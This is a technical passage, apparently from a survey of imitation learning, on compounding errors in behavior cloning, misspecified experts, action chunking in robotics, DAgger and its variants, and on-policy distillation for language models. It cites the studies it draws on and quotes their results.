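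In two other tasks, the shortfall rose with the length of the task, slightly when a car had to dodge obstacles on a grid and clearly when a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert becoming more complicated. The bracket expert's weights grew with the length of the string, which suggests that the learner needs a larger policy class to represent it. This is consistent with the bound, which grows with $|\Pi|$. In all four tasks the learner had the same design as the expert, so the experiments support the theorem where its main assumption holds but can't show how often that assumption holds elsewhere.

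The guarantee also weakens if the learner uses a separate policy for every time step. Suppose there are 100 states and two actions. A single policy for the whole task involves 100 binary choices, while separate policies for 1,000 time steps involve 100,000. The logarithm of $|\Pi|$ is then proportional to $T$, so with a reward at every step the bound is quadratic in $T$ again. Offline imitation cannot avoid quadratic growth in this case, but the case is rare in practice because almost all applied work uses a single network for all time steps.

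Experts who act at random are a more common exception. One observation can distinguish a driver who always turns left at a junction from one who always turns right, but it takes thousands to distinguish a driver who turns left half the time from one who does so 51% of the time. The shortfall therefore falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. With a reward at every step, the worst case is roughly

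$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

For a fixed number of demonstrations, the total shortfall is still proportional to $T$, so the error doesn't compound. But the number of demonstrations needed to keep the shortfall below a fixed amount grows quadratically. A task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many demonstrations, whereas with a deterministic expert it would need ten times as many. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this quadratic growth in general, even if it can query the expert during training. If no single action changes the expected reward by much, the number needed is again proportional to $T$.

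### Experts the learner cannot represent

All these guarantees assume that the expert's policy is in the learner's class. When it isn't, the learner may pick a bad policy even though its class contains a good one. An invented example shows how. Suppose a learner can represent only two policies:

- The fair-weather policy copies the expert perfectly except on the one drive in 1,000 when it snows. On those drives it gives the expert's action a probability of only 0.001 at every decision.
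- The sloppy policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.995 at every decision, whatever the weather.

The fair-weather policy has an average log loss per decision of 0.0069 and the sloppy policy 0.0050, so minimizing log loss selects the sloppy policy, however many demonstrations there are. But the fair-weather policy matches the expert from start to finish on 99.9% of drives. The sloppy policy does so on 95% of drives with 10 decisions, 61% with 100, and 0.7% with 1,000.

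Rohatgi and colleagues analyzed this problem in general. They compare the policy that a training method selects with the best policy in the class, using the squared Hellinger distance from the expert's rollouts:

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(\hat\pi,\pi^\star)\;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm H}^2(\pi,\pi^\star)+(\text{a term that vanishes with enough data}).$$

In a realizable problem the minimum is zero, so the factor $C$ has no effect. In a misspecified problem, $C$ for the log loss grows at least in proportion to $T$ in the worst case, and it can be infinite if a policy gives zero probability to an action the expert takes. For a task scored by its outcome, the guarantee on the reward then weakens with the square root of $T$.

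Changing the loss only helps up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each decision can, in the worst case, multiply the best policy's error by a factor of at least order $T$. The proof is weaker evidence about practice than it sounds, because the best policy in their example has an error of only $2^{-T}$, which is still tiny when multiplied by $T$. For the log loss, however, they also give examples where the error is of ordinary size.

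A method called the ρ-estimator keeps $C$ constant. It compares policies by the probability they give to complete rollouts and caps how much any one rollout can count, so in the invented example the snowy drives could not outweigh the other 999. But it has to find the policy that does best in its worst comparison with another policy in the class, which is impractical for large classes. If a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ constant even for a simple family of next-token predictors. When there are only two possible tokens, more computation can reduce the factor from $T$ to about $T/K$ for any fixed $K$.

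An expert with better information than the learner is a common cause of misspecification. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied simulated robots that learn to walk from camera images by copying an expert that sees the simulator's exact state. A single image doesn't show how fast a leg is moving, so the learner has to infer the speed from several images.

Let $q_t$ be the average probability that the learner's best guess about the hidden state at decision $t$ is wrong. If the total reward is at most 1, a learner that estimates the state as well as possible and then acts as the expert would has a shortfall of at most

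$$2\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t.$$

With $q_t = 0.001$ throughout, the bound is 0.2 for 100 decisions and 1, the entire reward, for 500. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the error will grow. Whether it does depends largely on whether the uncertainty persists. If the robot's movements are predictable, each new image can help narrow down the hidden state, whereas random disturbances keep adding uncertainty. Song and colleagues found that imitation could compete with reinforcement learning from images when the dynamics were deterministic, but that random dynamics could leave an error that no amount of training removes. In their experiments, imitation did worse relative to reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors. Training the expert with extra motor noise sometimes made it easier to copy.

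### LeCun's argument about language models

In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied the compounding argument to language models. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is then

$$(1-e)^n.$$

For $e = 0.001$, this is 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% after 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the talk among the sources of speculation that compounding is a fundamental limitation of models that write one token at a time.

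The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. But the same model produces every token, and its errors often have a common cause, such as a misunderstood question. Suppose a model writes 1,000-token answers and averages one error per answer. If the errors are independent, 37% of its answers contain none. If they come in bursts, with 100 errors in one answer out of every 100, 99% of its answers contain none.

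LeCun's formula also assumes that $e$ stays the same for longer answers. For a realizable, deterministic expert, the bound proved by Foster and colleagues rules this out, because it limits the chance of any departure from the expert in a complete rollout, regardless of the rollout's length. If errors are spread evenly, the error rate per token must therefore fall as the demonstrations get longer. The sloppy policy in the example above does fit the formula exactly, with $e = 0.005$. So the formula can describe a model that is too limited to represent the people it imitates, as a language model may well be, but such a model doesn't have to fail this way.

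The remaining assumption is that the text can never return to a correct path after an error. This is reasonable for an answer that the model can't revise, such as a single final number, but not for a software agent that runs its program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line. If the agent repairs 99% of its errors before it hands in the work, the effective error rate per token falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the chance of a correct result after 10,000 tokens rises from 0.0045% to 90%.

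By late 2026, language-model agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens and the agent succeeds half the time, the formula implies that $e$ is about 7 in a million. This success is hard to reconcile with the pessimistic conclusion, which requires a substantial error rate that better training can't reduce and errors that the agent can't repair. It doesn't refute the algebra, since some value of $e$ fits any success rate. We also can't tell from this success whether the agents make fewer mistakes, make them in clusters or correct more of them. And it is weak evidence about imitation alone, because developers also train these agents with reinforcement learning.

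### Actions on a continuous scale

A language model can choose exactly the same token as its expert, but a robot that sets a motor's voltage will almost never match its expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case. A learner that sees $n$ exact values of a smooth curve can estimate the rest with an average error of about $1/n$, but its expected 0-1 loss is still 1 because its estimates are almost never exactly right. The guarantees for both the 0-1 loss and the log loss depend on exact matches, so they are of little use for such a learner. Its performance depends instead on whether small differences from the expert shrink or grow.

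Errors can compound even in a stable system, meaning one in which the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this by constructing systems that are stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them, but in which the learner's error can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

The construction uses two systems, each with its own expert. The learner doesn't know which of the two it is in. Each system has a forward and a sideways direction, and after the first step the demonstrations contain no sideways movement, so they look the same in both systems. The learner's own small error at the first step then pushes it sideways. Let $x_t$ be its sideways displacement and $a$ the strength of its response, so that it applies a correction of $a$ times $x_t$. For one choice of the construction's parameters, a learner that copies the expert's forward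 behavior has

$$x_{t+1}=(1.4+a)\,x_t \;\text{ in system 1,}\qquad x_{t+1}=(a-0.9)\,x_t \;\text{ in system 2.}$$

The expert in system 1 uses $a=-1.4$ and the expert in system 2 uses $a=0.9$. Each removes the displacement in one step, but either response would multiply the size of the displacement by 2.3 in the other system. The best compromise is $a=-0.25$, which makes the size grow by 15% per step in both systems, or about a thousandfold in 50 steps.

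Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems settle down by themselves. But the learner can't do nothing if it is to copy the expert's forward behavior, and that behavior cancels the effect that keeps system 1 stable. In an experiment on a system of this kind, random actions kept the error lower than any of the learned policies. With ordinary behavior cloning, the policy's error when run rose during training while its loss on held-out demonstrations fell.

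Inferring the expert's goal from the same recordings doesn't help. Inverse reinforcement learning might identify the right goal, but the recordings don't show how each system responds to a sideways push. The proof restricts only the kind of policy the learner ends up with, so it applies however the learner finds that policy, even if the learner knows the cost it should minimize. An inverse method that can try actions in the real system could avoid this problem, since a single push would show which system it is in.

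The result covers policies that are smooth, respond only to the current state and add the same kind of noise in every state. Other policies can avoid the growth in this construction. A policy with memory can identify which system it is in by comparing its last action with the state that followed. A policy that alternates between the two experts' responses will use the right one within two steps, after the displacement has grown by a factor of at most 2.3.

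A learner that knows the dynamics can also limit compounding errors by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable. If the expert's demonstrations vary enough to include small sideways movements, plain behavior cloning can learn the right response, and its error no longer grows exponentially. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when a system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, no offline method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

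Exponential growth is therefore possible with continuous actions, but not inevitable. Walker2d's joint commands are also continuous, yet the learner's shortfall there hardly changed between 50 and 500 decisions.

### Robots that commit to several actions at once

Most robot policies now use *action chunking*, in which they predict a series of actions from one observation and carry out several before looking again. Robots usually succeed more often this way, even though they should be worse at correcting errors. One reason, Simchowitz and colleagues suggest, is that a stable system can absorb errors while the robot isn't reacting to them. Other researchers have pointed out that chunking reduces the number of separate decisions, or that it reproduces the smooth sequences of movement in human demonstrations.

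In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) used a control to separate these explanations. Their *delayed* policy chooses one action at every step, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It therefore acts on old information, as a chunking policy does, but doesn't commit to a sequence of actions. They compared the policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic. The table gives success rates in percent.

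| Tasks | Current observation, one action | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90 the fixed delay did better than chunking, so making fewer decisions can't explain the improvement there. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons old observations help. People pause, for example to check their grip on a drawer handle before pulling. A policy that sees only the present can't tell how long the pause has lasted, but an observation from before the pause helps predict when it will end. Older observations also come from a time when the robot had drifted less, so they look more like the demonstrations.

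The second reason concerns compounding. Lazzati and colleagues constructed a smooth, deterministic environment in which the error of an ordinary one-step policy grows as $2^T\varepsilon$. With chunks of $k$ actions, or a delay of $k$ steps, the error is at most of order $(k+1)^{T/k}\varepsilon$, provided the policy predicts later actions as accurately as immediate ones. For 100 decisions and $k=25$, the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ falls from about $10^{30}$ to about 457,000. Both figures are worst cases that don't resemble a working robot, but the same bound covers chunking and delay, so the theory gives chunking no advantage.

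But a fixed delay recovered only about half of the improvement on Tool Hang, so something else must contribute. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from observations of many ages. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that it therefore benefits the way a group of separately trained predictors does when they make different mistakes. To test this, they took a chunking policy and picked the age of the observation at random at every step. The results, in the last column, were close to chunking's, though about three points lower on Square and Tool Hang.

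*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured what happens to an error after the robot makes it, using twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many thousands of moments, Goyal added a small random error to one action, about as large as the policy's typical error, and tracked how far the robot strayed from its original course. In one version, the robot carried out the remaining actions unchanged. In the other, the policy used a new observation to choose a new action at every step. Goyal classed a moment as stable if the deviation clearly shrank by at least half over the measured period, and as unstable if it clearly at least doubled.

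In each set of recordings, at most 5.5% of moments were stable over 24 steps without new decisions, and between 3% and 31% were unstable. The rest showed no clear change. Over 8 steps, between 40% and 85% were unstable. Deviations typically grew fast at first and then leveled off. Errors seldom faded as they would in an exponentially stable system, but they didn't usually keep growing exponentially either, so neither of the theory's simple cases fits these tasks. Goyal added one error at a time and followed it for only 24 steps, so the measurements don't show how the many errors in a real rollout combine.

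Letting the policy react to new observations rarely made a deviation shrink. Almost none of the moments that were unstable when the robot acted without new observations became stable when the policy could react. This fits the finding that robots lose little by acting on old observations, since new ones help only if the policy can correct the errors they reveal. The task-specific policies in the study were trained only on demonstrations, with no examples of recovery from a deliberate disturbance. Goyal recommends adding such examples to the training so that the policy learns to recover after it strays.

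## Correcting the learner on its own states: DAgger and on-policy distillation

Goyal's advice to train robots on recoveries doesn't specify where the examples should come from. An engineer can create them by disturbing the robot at random, but those disturbances may not resemble the robot's own mistakes. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) takes its examples from the mistakes the robot makes.

### The algorithm

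Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger as a loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings by behavior cloning.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add these state-action pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

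After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In the simplest version, the learner has full control during step 2, and the expert's answers go only into the dataset. In a variant, the expert's action replaces the learner's with a probability that shrinks each round, because the early policies are poor and may otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

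### Why some policy must do well on its own states

Minimizing the learner's error on its own states is circular, because changing the policy changes the states it visits. Ross and colleagues addressed this with online learning theory. In an online learning problem, a weather forecaster might commit to a forecasting rule each morning and find out each evening how wrong it was. The theory doesn't require the days to be similar. The forecaster's *regret* is their average error minus the average error of the best single rule chosen in hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if its regret approaches zero as the days go by. Under certain conditions, using the rule that would have done best on all the previous days is a no-regret method.

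DAgger does the same with policies in place of rules and rounds in place of days. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that acts in round $i$, and let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error rate of any policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. After $N$ rounds, no regret means

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}+\gamma_N,$$

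where $\gamma_N$ shrinks toward zero. Each term on the left is a policy's error rate on the states it visited itself, which is the quantity that matters in use. The best policy in the sequence can't be worse than the average, so its error rate on its own states is at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$.

This is also why DAgger keeps the data from earlier rounds. A learner trained only on the latest round might learn to steer away from the left edge of the road, drift to the right in the next round, and then forget how to avoid the left edge while learning to avoid the right one.

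The guarantee is weak when $\varepsilon_N$, the error rate of the best single policy on the pooled data, is high. A learner too limited to handle both normal driving and recoveries will have a high $\varepsilon_N$ after any number of rounds. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which the loss of a neural network generally isn't. The required number of rounds grows at least roughly in proportion to the horizon, so a long task would need thousands. Engineers typically stop after three to twenty, so the theory gives them reason to expect DAgger to help but doesn't establish how well it works in practice.

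### Recoverability

The learner's total cost depends on both its error rate on its own states and $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A learner with a low error rate can therefore still have a high cost if $u$ is large. A task has good *recoverability* when $u$ is small.

To see how $u$ enters, suppose the learner drives for the first $t$ decisions and the expert drives for the rest. With $t=0$ the total cost is the expert's, and with $t=T$ it is the learner's. Raising $t$ by one hands a single decision from the expert to the learner, in a state the learner reached by itself, and the expert drives from then on. If the two agree on that decision, the cost doesn't change. If they disagree, it rises by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ changes gives

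$$K(\hat\pi)\;\le\;K(\pi^\star)+uT\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the learner's error rate on its own states.

Suppose a task takes 1,000 decisions and the learner's error rate is 0.0001. If a good driver needs about ten steps to get back to the middle of the road, $u$ is about 10 and the bound on the extra cost is 1. No expert can recover a bicycle that has tipped too far, so in that case $u$ is about 1,000 and the bound is 100, the same as the quadratic bound for behavior cloning at that error rate. Expert correction therefore works best on tasks where the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

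### Two video games

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space where the kart can fall off at any point. The learner steered by a weighted sum of screen colors, as in Bagnell's video-game example. A person supplied the correct steering for one lap per round, about 1,000 images. With behavior cloning, more laps again brought no improvement because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that chooses at random among the policies from all its rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

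In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of each button press. The learner saw only features of the screen. The behavior-cloning policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get past one at close range. DAgger added those stuck positions to the training data. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples, Mario covered about 2,980 units per stage, and stages averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The distance rose to 3,030 when the planner acted half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on, perhaps because this freed Mario from obstacles and so produced more varied data. Learning was much slower when the planner's share shrank by only a tenth per round.

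DAgger's improvement was small where little of the input depended on the learner's actions. In a handwriting test, the program read a word letter by letter, using its guess at one letter to help with the next. It got 82% of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained on correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger.

These results don't contradict the proof by Foster and colleagues that behavior cloning already avoids compounding errors and that no interactive method can do better in the worst case, because that proof applies only to experts the learner can represent. A weighted sum of pixels probably can't reproduce a person's steering, and a learner that sees only the screen can't reproduce a planner that reads the game's memory.

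### Disagreements that cost more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) object that this can produce terrible policies when driving near a cliff. Once the learner has driven off, the expert can only hold the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that immediately drives off the cliff could therefore have a very low error rate on its own states.

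The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Suppose one policy makes 20 minor mistakes per drive, each adding 0.1 to the cost, and another makes a single mistake that adds 500. DAgger with the 0-1 loss rates the second policy as better because it makes fewer mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), weights mistakes by their consequences. The learner drives until a random moment, tries some action, and hands control to the expert, who finishes the drive. The cost from that moment on is the action's *cost-to-go*. The learner then trains on all the data so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. As the number of rounds grows, the total cost of the best policy from these rounds exceeds the expert's by at most $T\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost-to-go of the best policy the learner can represent.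 The factor $u$ disappears because the loss already includes each mistake's effect on later cost.

This takes more work than DAgger, because the expert has to finish a whole drive to evaluate one action and somebody has to measure the cost. It can also mislead a learner much weaker than its expert. Suppose a short road to the destination runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. Turning onto the short road has a low cost-to-go, because the cost-to-go assumes the expert will keep driving, and the expert can handle that road without trouble. A learner that can't handle it will turn onto it anyway and eventually fall, even though it could have managed the long one.

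OVI, a method introduced in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need to observe rewards. It trains a policy against an opponent that picks from a set of candidate value functions, each of which assigns an expected future reward to every action. The opponent picks the one that makes the learner's departures from the expert look worst. If the set contains the expert's true value function, a policy that does well against the worst candidate also does well in reality. The learner then has to represent only how good each action is, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy, for instance when the expert chooses arbitrarily among equally good actions.

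Viano and colleagues proved that, under this assumption alone, the number of demonstrations any offline method needs will grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. In simulated control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI did better than both DAgger and behavior cloning, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. So interaction can reduce how much the learner has to represent, as well as teach it to recover from mistakes.

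### Experts who are not in control

All these methods assume that the expert gives good answers in the learner's states, but a person may not do so when the steering wheel they are holding has no effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by watching how the car responds, and in plain DAgger it doesn't respond to them. If control switches randomly between the person and the learner, the wheel seems to lag. People then tend to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when their corrections make an aircraft swing more and more widely.

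In human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the expert judges that it is in danger. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset, so the expert is always driving when providing labels.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 meters. All the policies started from 10,000 examples of human driving, followed by five rounds of about 2,000 more. In simulation, plain DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control more often, which fits the explanation about lag. They also used a real car that had to avoid simulated obstacles:

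| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little driving for these counts to carry much statistical weight. The method also requires a person who can spot danger and react in time, which rules out some tasks. The no-regret argument no longer applies directly, because it depends on labels from a fair sample of the learner's states, and here the expert labels only the stretches where they chose to step in.

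### Corrections for robots

Human-gated DAgger suits robots because a person can watch a robot arm and take over by remote control. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used it on a two-armed robot whose hands have 20 joints each. If the operator's fingers are in a different position from the robot's when they take over, the robot's hand jerks, and the recording begins with the operator lining up their fingers instead of correcting the mistake.

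Their system stores the last five seconds of the robot's positions, so the operator can return it to a point before things went wrong. A display helps the operator match the robot's pose, and the hand's commands then switch over gradually across two seconds. After 200 demonstrations per task and some rounds of correction, the robot picked up a marker, uncapped it, and wrote a word in 20 out of 20 trials. Twenty straight successes are still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. Passing the marker between hands also required reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues didn't use corrections for turning the marker within one hand, because rewinding the robot doesn't put the marker back where it was.

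Comparing DAgger with plain behavior cloning is fair only if both methods get the same amount of data. *DreamVLA* (2026) makes such a comparison on four tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The DAgger learner started with 200 expert trajectories and received 200 more in each round, while the behavior cloning baseline received 800 expert trajectories and no corrections. The table shows success rates (%) over 100 trials.

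| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert trajectories | 0 | 51 | 59 | 0 |
| After one DAgger round | 17 | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| After two rounds | 30 | 54 | 62 | 7 |
| After three rounds | 54 | 60 | 69 | 18 |
| 800 expert trajectories | 0 | 54 | 57 | 0 |

On the first and last tasks, quadrupling the number of demonstrations did not help, while collecting the same number of trajectories with DAgger made success possible. On the middle two, cloning already worked about half the time, and DAgger's advantage is small enough that much of it might be due to chance.

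Corrections take an expert's time, but a robot that already has broad training may need few of them. *FlowDAgger* (2026) reports that ten corrections raised a real robot's success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%, compared with 63% for ordinary fine-tuning. The robot also needs fewer corrections as its policy improves. In *Recova* (2026), people had to take over in seven of eight attempts at drawing a mahjong tile in the first round, and in none of seven by the fourth.

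Engineers also have to decide how much of each corrected attempt to train on. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot folded boxes and hung up jackets. Training on whole corrected attempts raised its average progress through the two tasks from 7% to 80% in two rounds, while training on only the moments of human control raised it to 70%. Each round got the robot further into the task, so the next round's corrections dealt with later steps.

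Corrections also vary. A person might always lower a plug to the same height but approach from a different side each time. *BEE* (2026) treats corrections as limits on reinforcement learning instead of actions to copy. It keeps the robot close to the person's corrections where they agree and gives it more freedom where they vary. Its average success rate across the tasks was 91%, compared with 58% for the better of two other reinforcement-learning methods.

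### Failures that corrections leave in place

DAgger targets errors that come from drifting into unfamiliar states, so researchers can use it to test whether drift causes a failure. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* to find out why action chunking helps robots. If chunking helps by limiting compounding errors, DAgger's corrections should remove most of chunking's advantage.

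Zeng and colleagues trained a simulated robot to pick up a table leg, insert it into the tabletop and screw it in. The robot learned from one of two scripted experts. The first chose its actions from the two most recent camera frames, which the robot could also see. The second had a memory and plans that were hidden from the robot. For example, it paused for set lengths of time and repeated its alignment movements a set number of times. After 200 demonstrations, the researchers ran three rounds of human-gated DAgger, with 40 corrections per round. For each correction, they marked the moment when a failed attempt went wrong, reset the simulation to that moment and recorded the expert finishing the task.

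For learners trained by the expert without memory, the corrections shifted the advantage slightly toward carrying out fewer actions before looking again. For the other learners, they made no noticeable difference to the best number of actions. The corrections fixed missed insertions and botched screwing, but robots trained by the expert with a memory still hovered over the leg or kept realigning it without moving on. Two frames are too few to keep track of pauses and repetitions, and the corrections contained more of both because they came from the same expert.

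The study used DAgger on only one task, with memory effects that the researchers had designed. Still, it distinguishes two kinds of failure that look alike to an observer. Correction helps when the learner lacks examples for a state, but not when the right action depends on something the learner can't see in that state. In that case, correction may even reinforce the confusion.

### A language model as the expert

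On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The learner is called the student, and the expert is a second language model called the teacher. The usual alternative is to fine-tune the student on text the teacher wrote, which is behavior cloning.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The teacher reads the answer and computes, at each position, the probability it would have given to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

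$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_S}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. This is the learner-first divergence, or reverse KL.

In practice, developers often estimate each divergence from only the token the student chose, by taking the logarithm of the student's probability for that token divided by the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =" and continues with "54", to which it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.001. The estimate is 6.4, a large penalty, and training makes "54" less likely. If the student had written "56", with a probability of 0.3 against the teacher's 0.98, the estimate would be −1.2 and training would make "56" more likely.

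On-policy distillation differs from DAgger in some details. DAgger stores all its old data, while on-policy distillation usually trains on fresh text and then discards it. DAgger records one action per state, whereas a teacher model can give a probability for every possible next token. The two practical objections to DAgger are also much weaker here, because a teacher model can score a long answer in one pass and doesn't need the physical feedback that a human driver relies on to choose the right action.

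### Noisy experts

On-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning on the teacher's text even when teacher and student have the same design. This is puzzling, because the student can then represent the teacher, and in that case the proof by Foster and colleagues leaves no room for interaction to help in the worst case. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suggest that the teacher makes occasional slips. They model it as

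$$\pi^\star_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^\star+\eta\,\nu,$$

so at each decision the expert follows the good policy $\pi^\star$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$. The learner gets to see only the noisy expert, but its goal is to do as well as the clean one.

For offline learning, they proved that the number of demonstrations required can grow in proportion to

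$$(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}.$$

In the worst case, a slip leads to states that provide no further information about the task, so a demonstration is useful only up to its first slip. If the expert slips on 1% of decisions, about one demonstration in 23,000 contains no slip in 1,000 decisions. The factor in the formula is about 24,000 for $T=1{,}000$ and about 550 million for $T=2{,}000$. Knowing exactly how the noise works doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the data.

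Interaction avoids this problem because the learner's actions determine the next state. An expert mistake corrupts one label without affecting the rest of the rollout, and over many rounds the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the horizon. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is spread thinly over many actions, the number of rounds doesn't grow with the horizon, even when the learner doesn't know the noise.

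They tested the idea on a small model that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each intermediate result. With a clean expert, most methods worked and behavior cloning learned fastest, as the earlier theory predicts. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of making its first error at each token, and every token after that error was random. Neither behavior cloning nor standard on-policy distillation learned anything from over a million interactions with this expert. Only versions in which the student always wrote its most probable token succeeded, reaching perfect accuracy. A student that samples its tokens makes extra errors, after which this expert's advice was useless.

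The second test used grade-school math problems, with a teacher about four times the student's size. Raising the randomness of the teacher's sampling cut its accuracy from 60% to zero. Only one method learned anything useful from this more random teacher, and it again had the student write its most probable tokens. With the less random teacher, every interactive method clearly beat behavior cloning, but the student's limited capacity could also explain this advantage.

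The theorem therefore gives a sound reason to prefer interaction when experts make mistakes. It explains the success of standard on-policy distillation less well, because the standard method failed in both noisy tests. The noise model is also simple, whereas real teachers make more mistakes at difficult points than at easy ones. The theorem for unknown noise covers only deterministic experts.

### Teachers on unfamiliar text

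A teacher model may be given student text unlike any it would have written. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving a teacher the first part of a student's solution to a competition math problem and having it finish the solution. The table shows how often the final answer was right, averaged over five sets of problems.

| Share of the solution written by the student | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
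|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |
| *The student alone* | 12.5% | 29.6% |

A student averages the same score whether it continues its own partial solutions or writes the whole solution, so a teacher is useful only if it scores above the last row. Qwen3-4B scored 48 points higher than its student on fresh problems and 10 points higher when the student had already written nine tenths of the solution.

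Half a solution may contain a mistake that anyone would find hard to undo, so some of the drop isn't due to unfamiliar text. But Zhang and colleagues avoided much of the drop by cutting student solutions off at random points and training the teacher by reinforcement learning to reach the right answer from there. Qwen3-4B's accuracy after half a student solution rose from 29% to 50%, although its accuracy on fresh problems fell from 61% to 54%.

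Students also learned more from the adapted teachers. With Qwen3-4B, adapting the teacher raised the student's average score after distillation from 31.5% to 35.3%. With the DeepSeek teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's score by only 0.6 points, and adapting the teacher increased that gain to 3.7. In both cases, giving the teacher the same amount of extra training on fresh problems helped less, so practice on student text had a benefit beyond that of extra training. In a third pairing, the improvement was 0.8 points, which is weak evidence without repeated runs.

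The teacher's small lead over the student can't be the whole reason that distillation stalls. On nearly complete student solutions, the two unadapted teachers led their students by 10 and 7 points, yet ordinary distillation raised one student's score by 19 points and the other's by less than one. The experiments also include no comparison with teacher-written text of the same length, which would show how much of the loss comes from the student's style and mistakes.

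As the student improves, its writing changes, so the teacher's practice material goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second round for Qwen3-4B with new text from the improved student, much as DAgger collects new states from each new policy. The student gained another 1.3 points, though some of that may have come from training both models for longer.

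## Skills the learner cannot reproduce: what the best copy then means

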